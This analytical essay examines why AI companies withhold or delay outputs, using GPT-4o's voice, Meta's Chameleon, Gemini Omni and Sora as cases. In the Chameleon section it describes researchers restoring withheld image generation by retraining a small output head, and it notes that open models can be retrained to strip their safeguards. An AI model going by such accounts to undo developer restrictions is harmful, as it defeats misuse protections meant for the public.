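If the model answers 97% of the questions correctly on a single try, it makes 15 mistakes. The tester could ask every question five times and count it as passed only if all five answers are right. If errors were random, the score would drop to 0.97⁵, or about 86%. The stricter score is more relevant to someone who sends thousands of photographs through a model without checking the answers.

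The tester would also want to know why the model fails. If three-quarters of the mistakes came from misreading a picture, that share would be hard to interpret without knowing how many of the questions involved pictures. If nine in ten did, it would even suggest that pictures were easier for the model than text. It would be more useful to check whether the model corrects its mistakes when it has more time to reason.

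Extra reasoning may not help with pictures, because the model can't recover detail that its encoder has lost. Suppose someone photographs a shelf and asks how many of the jars have lids. If the encoder gives nearly the same vectors to a jar with a lid and a jar without one, the language model can't tell them apart even after a thousand tokens of reasoning. More reasoning helps when the model can use it to get new information, for example by enlarging part of the picture. Google's agentic video feature can similarly fetch extra frames.

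The same distinction holds for sound. Billa found that the open speech models that received a speaker's tone of voice made little use of it. A list of modalities can't show such differences. A pharmacist who wants a model to read the labels on small bottles learns little from the entry "image: input only", and would learn more by photographing 50 bottles, asking the model about each one several times and counting the mistakes.

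## Why are outputs withheld or delayed after a model can produce them?

A withheld or delayed output has five common explanations: people could misuse it, it costs too much to serve, its quality is uneven, a law restricts it, or the company prefers to spend its resources elsewhere. A rival explanation is that the developer announced the ability before it was ready. Each explanation would tend to leave different evidence.

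| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Misuse risk | The developer blocks one specific function and releases the rest |
| Serving cost | The output ships with quotas, short lengths or a high price |
| Uneven quality | The output stays in small trials or previews |
| Legal duties | Access depends on the user's country |
| Commercial priorities | The output disappears when chips and staff move to another product |
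| Ability not ready | Nobody outside the company has used the output |

A company may withhold or delay an output for several reasons at once, such as misuse, quality and cost. When OpenAI postponed the trial of GPT-4o's voice in June 2024, it cited work on detecting and refusing certain content, on the user experience, and on infrastructure for millions of users.

### A voice that copied the user

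GPT-4o occasionally imitated users' voices during testing, which was unintended. The error is understandable because the network continues a sequence of sound that includes the user's voice. OpenAI's GPT-4o system card also describes deliberate imitation, which would make fraud by impersonation easier if users could upload a clip of someone and have the model speak in that person's voice.

As safeguards, OpenAI recorded voice actors to create a set of preset voices, then trained the model on example replies in the voice specified for the conversation. A separate classifier checks the sound as the model generates it and blocks the output if the speaker doesn't match the chosen preset.

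| Language of the conversation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

In OpenAI's own tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation (100% recall), and about four in 100 of its alarms in English were false (about 96% precision).

These figures don't show how often the classifier would interrupt an ordinary call. If the English test had 1,000 deviations and 1,000 normal clips, the classifier would have raised about 1,042 alarms, including false alarms on 42 normal clips, or 4.2% of them. If only one real conversation in 10,000 contained a deviation, the same error rate would produce about 420 false alarms for every correct one. The true error rate may be much lower, but OpenAI acknowledges that the system may disconnect more conversations than necessary when people aren't speaking English.

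OpenAI's existing safety training carried over to speech fairly well. On requests for harmful content, 5% of text replies and 7% of audio replies were unsafe. Much of the new safety work therefore dealt with the sound itself.

In this case, OpenAI gave a specific danger as its reason and measured how well its remedy worked. The risk of misuse explains well why users got preset voices rather than any voice they liked. It is harder to determine how much of the 134-day wait for the voice was due to these safeguards, because OpenAI was also working on quality and capacity.

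### Chameleon without its pictures

Meta (2024) released 7-billion and 34-billion-parameter versions of Chameleon to researchers on 18 June 2024. Both accepted text and images but generated only text. In the announcement, Meta acknowledged that "risks remain" and then said it was not releasing the image generation model "at this time". The order of these statements implies that concern about misuse was the reason, but Meta didn't say so directly or name a particular risk.

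Meta's post for a wider audience, *Releasing New AI Research Models to Accelerate Innovation at Scale* (2024), was less clear. It describes a model that can output any combination of text and images, and it says that Meta is releasing "key components" but not that image output is missing. Someone who read only that post would expect the downloaded model to generate images.

Outside researchers got the smaller version to generate images within weeks. In *ANOLE*, Chern, Su and colleagues (2024) froze most of the model and retrained only the part of the output head that scores image tokens. The training used 5,859 images and took about 30 minutes on eight A100 chips. That is about four chip-hours, which would cost about $8 at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

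The team trained fewer than 40 million parameters, which fits the size of the missing part. Chameleon has 8,192 image tokens, and a model of this type and size typically uses 4,096 weights to score each one, or 33.6 million in total. Training so few parameters could not teach a network to generate images from scratch, so most of what Chameleon needed must still have been in the weights that Meta published.

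This is strong evidence that Chameleon could already generate images, though it doesn't rule out concerns about quality. Chern and colleagues showed selected pictures, such as a cup of coffee beside a croissant, and didn't measure how often the model succeeded. Chameleon's tokeniser also made most small text illegible.

The restriction did little to stop anyone with modest skills and a few dollars. It may even have made matters slightly worse, because researchers who wanted Chameleon's pictures got them through a version from Chern and colleagues, who warn that they did no safety training for image generation. However, people can also retrain an open model to remove its safeguards, so any that Meta had included in a release with image generation might not have lasted long. Open image generators such as Stable Diffusion were already available, which limited the harm that either choice could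 do.

### Changing what someone says on video

According to Google DeepMind's May 2026 model card, Gemini Omni Flash can change people's speech when it edits a video. The company is restricting this ability while it works out how to offer it safely and responsibly. Google runs Gemini Omni on its own servers, so outsiders can't restore the ability by retraining the model.

Someone with a video of a mayor opening a library could turn the speech into a resignation while keeping the mayor's face, voice and surroundings. Viewers would have few clues that the speech was fake, because nearly everything else in the video would be real.

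Google described the ability and its reason for restricting it in general terms. The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* (2026) reports that outside coverage interpreted the decision as a retreat from deepfakes (realistic fake recordings of people). That interpretation is reasonable, but it comes from the coverage rather than from Google.

Google did release a related function with a check on consent. Users can create an avatar that looks and sounds like them, but they first have to record themselves speaking a series of numbers. This makes it harder to create an avatar of a stranger from a clip found online. Every Omni video also carries SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's tools can detect.

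Google's choices fit the misuse explanation well. It blocks edits that could make another person appear to say something they didn't, but it lets people use their own voice and has released the rest of the video editor.

Concern about misuse is a much weaker explanation for Omni's lack of still-image output. Google praises its existing image model, Nano Banana, in the launch announcement, so it has no general objection to letting people generate pictures. Google gave no reason for delaying Omni's image and audio output. It may see little urgency because customers can already get both from its other models, or Omni's images may not be good enough yet.

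### What does a second of video cost?

Google charges for Omni's video by the token. According to TrustList, which summarises Google's pricing page for version 1.2, a second of video at 720p counts as 5,792 output tokens, and a million of them cost $12:

5,792 × $12 / 1,000,000 = $0.0695

A second of video therefore costs about 7 cents. Text from the same model costs $9 per million tokens, so a 500-word page of about 700 tokens costs about 0.6 cents. One second of video costs about as much as 11 pages of text.

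The table adds two prices from Google's August price list, one for a cheaper text model and one for a model that generates audio. The table assumes that reading the page aloud takes 200 seconds.

| Output | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page of text, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 700 | $2.50 | $0.002 |
| Page of text, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | 700 | $9 | $0.006 |
| The same page as speech | 5,000 | $21 | $0.105 |
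| One second of video | 5,792 | $12 | $0.070 |
| Ten seconds of video | 57,920 | $12 | $0.695 |

Google's prices don't show its costs, since it may be making a large profit or selling at a loss to attract customers. Prices also change quickly. In July, *Gemini Omni Flash pricing* (Kira, 2026) gave the price as $17.50 per million tokens, or about 10 cents a second, and in November Nangia announced a 30% cut. A second of video would still need to become about 40 times cheaper to match the price of a page from Google's cheaper text model.

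Google may have limited the length of Omni's first clips because of this expense. Google Cloud limits the preview version to 57,920 output tokens, which is exactly ten seconds of video. The Next Web describes this cap as a deployment decision rather than a limit of the model, and Google raised it to 15 seconds in November. This fits the cost explanation, but Google didn't give cost as the reason in its launch announcement.

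Generating an image can take much more computation than generating text, even when the same network produces both. *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024) counts about 30 generated tokens for a caption from Chameleon. An image takes 1,024 tokens, and therefore about 34 times as many prediction steps.

On 27 March 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4o's image generation in ChatGPT, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that its GPUs (the chips that run its models) were "melting". He said OpenAI would temporarily limit image requests while it made generation more efficient, and that free users would soon get three images a day.

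The first week's 700 million images would have cost $14 million if all were low quality and $133 million if all were high quality, at the prices OpenAI set for programmers a month later. OpenAI's own costs may have been far lower, but demand was clearly large enough to strain its servers.

Here OpenAI said that capacity was the reason, and as expected, the output was available to users but rationed. Cost alone is a less convincing explanation for the ten months before the release, because OpenAI could have offered subscribers, say, five images a day in 2024 and raised the limit later. It may have preferred to wait until it could also serve free users, but that is speculation.

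### Was the ability ready?

A model can produce an output long before the output is good enough to sell. Suppose a tester asked GPT-4o for a café menu in June 2024 and got a realistic image of one with half the dishes misspelt. The model could generate images, but the feature would not have been ready.

The evidence on GPT-4o's images fits this middle position. The red teamers' access shows that the ability existed by the end of June, but some of the further training that OpenAI credits for the images' quality may have come later. Without seeing the red teamers' images, outsiders can't judge how much the quality improved before the release.

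Amazon's any-to-any model is a simpler case because Amazon announced it as a plan. The incomplete preview a year later suggests the full model took longer to build than expected, and there is no sign that Amazon was withholding a finished one. Amazon did not give this explanation; it is inferred from the dates and the list of outputs.

Google's 2023 report on Gemini 1.0 is harder to interpret because its example of native image output shows that the model succeeded once, but not how often it failed. The model may have been unreliable, too expensive or both.

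Uneven quality doesn't always delay a release. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Omni has trouble with consistency across edits, complex motion and accurate text, yet Google launched Omni's video output the day it announced the model. A user who gets a garbled shop sign can try again, although another ten-second attempt costs about 70 cents at the current price. An error in a live conversation is harder to undo, which may be one reason OpenAI tested GPT-4o's voice with a small group first.

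### Labelling laws and regional gaps

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generators of images, audio, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect that it is artificial. Organisations that publish deepfakes must also disclose that the content is artificial, with lighter rules for evidently artistic or satirical work.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Violations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission had proposed giving generators already on the market extra time to add the machine-readable marks, so the duty to mark is clearest for systems launched after 2 August.

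The labelling rules are a poor explanation for missing outputs. They also cover text, so they don't specifically discourage companies from releasing images or sound. Google already adds SynthID to every clip from Omni, so marking video is feasible. The delays to GPT-4o's voice and images came well before the rules applied.

Other laws may have affected where people could use an output. When OpenAI first released Sora in late 2024, it excluded the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, the same countries it had left out of its wider voice release that September. In its note on availability, OpenAI promised wider access in the coming months but gave no reason for the exclusions.

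The EU's AI Act can't fully explain this pattern, because the United Kingdom and Switzerland aren't bound by it. Both have data protection laws similar to the EU's, so privacy is a more plausible common factor. Meta's Llama 3.2 models answered only in text, yet their licence had an EU exclusion, which suggests that generated media weren't the only concern. These inferences from maps and licences explain why a user in Paris waited longer than one in New York, but they don't explain why there was a delay in both places.

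Copyright is a better-documented reason for restricting an output. In the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI lists the model's music filters and the trial's ban on singing among its measures against generating copyrighted content. These restrictions left ordinary speech available.

### Why OpenAI gave up Sora

Although Sora was never an output of GPT-4o, it is the best-documented case of a company giving up a whole modality.

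OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would discontinue Sora. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* confirms that the app and website closed in April as planned. The company also ruled out video generation in ChatGPT, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026).

In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*, OpenAI officially attributed the Sora app's closure to the company's narrower focus and growing demand for computing power. It said the Sora team would continue its research on simulating the world, with robotics as the goal.

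OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, explained further in an interview with Kantrowitz (*OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). He ranked a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems as the top two priorities, and said that OpenAI wouldn't have enough computing power even for those. Sora was also on a different "branch of the tech tree" from the GPT models, so OpenAI had to develop and run two separate lines of technology.

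Brockman contrasted Sora with image generation, which he said OpenAI kept because it uses the GPT architecture. He said speech is part of the same line. If he is right, building an output into the main family of models can protect it from being cut. But Brockman also said that images were very popular in ChatGPT, while Sora was losing users. Popularity alone could explain why OpenAI kept image generation and dropped Sora.

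Reporters published figures that OpenAI's statement had left out. Axios cited a 45% fall in Sora downloads by January. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, Sora was losing about $1 million a day, and its daily users had fallen from a peak of around a million to less than half that. The loss works out to more than $2 a day per daily user, or over $60 a month, compared with the $20 price of a ChatGPT Plus subscription.

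Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) cites a much higher estimate from Forbes, that OpenAI was spending $15 million a day on making videos. At Google's November price, that would buy more than 21 million ten-second clips a day, or over 21 for each user at Sora's peak, but free users could make about five. The estimate looks high, even though Sora may have cost more per second than Omni does now and spending isn't the same as a net loss.

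Training costs mattered as well as serving costs. Sora's team had proposed a new model that would generate videos inside ChatGPT, but OpenAI reportedly abandoned video because training another video model would be so expensive. Sora 2 Pro had also slipped to 19th place in a ranking of video generators, so OpenAI would have had to spend heavily to catch up.

Others suspected that legal risk played a part in Sora's closure. Axios pointed out that closing it removed a source of copyright and safety problems before OpenAI offered its shares to the public. Celebrities' estates had complained about unauthorised videos. This explanation is plausible, but Axios inferred it and OpenAI didn't confirm it.

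The decision also ended an agreement under which Disney was to invest $1 billion and license more than 200 characters. Reuters' *OpenAI drops AI video tool Sora, startling Disney, sources say* (2026) reports that a Disney team heard the news 30 minutes after a meeting with OpenAI about a joint project. OpenAI had published a post on Sora's safety standards a day before the public announcement. A newly discovered danger seems unlikely to have forced the closure, especially as executives had been debating Sora's future for some time.

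Sora may return under another company. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* says Sora was originally closed as part of a wider cut to projects that used a lot of server capacity. 杨 (2026), in *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, summarises the reported plan to hand Sora to a new company, which would develop it into a tool for professional film-makers. The new company's founders include the film producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sora's former research leader, Bill Peebles. In October, the terms had not been settled, and it wasn't clear whether the company would receive the model's weights. The talks are consistent with the official explanation, since a company that lacks chips could reasonably let another company run its video model.

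### Outputs that shipped at once

Some outputs have reached users on the day they were announced, even when they were expensive and easy to misuse. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) announced a model that generated video with dialogue and sound effects, and OpenAI released it the same day. The app, which let people insert themselves into videos, at first required free users to have an invitation. Gemini Omni's video output also became available to subscribers on the day Google announced it.

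These releases show that companies can respond to misuse risk and serving cost with filters and quotas instead of delaying an output. OpenAI named sexual deepfakes and images of child abuse as its most serious concerns for the first version of Sora. It blocked requests for them and monitored uploads. Google released Omni with a watermark, a ten-second limit and one function blocked.

A same-day release may only mean that the announcement came late, though. OpenAI released the first Sora about ten months after previewing it in February 2024, and it could have tested Sora 2 for just as long before announcing it.

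### Is safety a convenient reason?

Companies have a motive to cite safety when they withhold an output, because caution sounds better than admitting that the output is unreliable or too expensive to offer. Outsiders can rarely check the real reason. Altman's later comments on Sora illustrate the problem.

In an interview published in early April, Altman said that OpenAI needed to concentrate its computing power and product work on automated researchers and companies (Business Today, 2026). Çelebi (2026), in *Altman reveals why Sora is coming to an end*, drew a different reason from the same interview, that OpenAI wanted to avoid the addictive features that would have made Sora commercially viable. In July, Altman said he got hooked on TikTok while studying it for Sora and scrolled for three hours one Saturday. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*,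 gives this as the reason for Sora's end in the headline, but gives computing power as the reason in the summary below it.

The concern about addiction and the explanation based on cost and priorities can both be true. If Sora could only make money by keeping people scrolling, OpenAI had to choose between a product that lost money and one it considered harmful. But the official statement in March mentioned only focus and computing, and OpenAI had launched Sora as a social video app six months earlier. The concern about addiction may be sincere, but the case for cost and priorities is much stronger because it appeared from the beginning and figures support it.

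A company's safety explanation is more credible if the company names a specific danger, aims the restriction at that danger, and widens access once there is a remedy. OpenAI met all three conditions with GPT-4o's voice. It described the imitation problem, published the classifier's accuracy and released the preset voices. Meta's explanation for Chameleon is the least credible, because Meta named no specific danger and outsiders could easily undo the restriction. The restriction was therefore ineffective, but Meta may still have imposed it for safety reasons.

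Gemini Omni's speech editing falls in between. The danger is obvious and the restriction is narrow. Google also had little to gain from revealing in a model card that its product could alter people's words, which is a reason to take its explanation seriously. But Google hasn't published criteria for lifting the restriction. It could make its explanation easier to check by stating what a safe version would need, such as proof that the person in the video agreed to the change.
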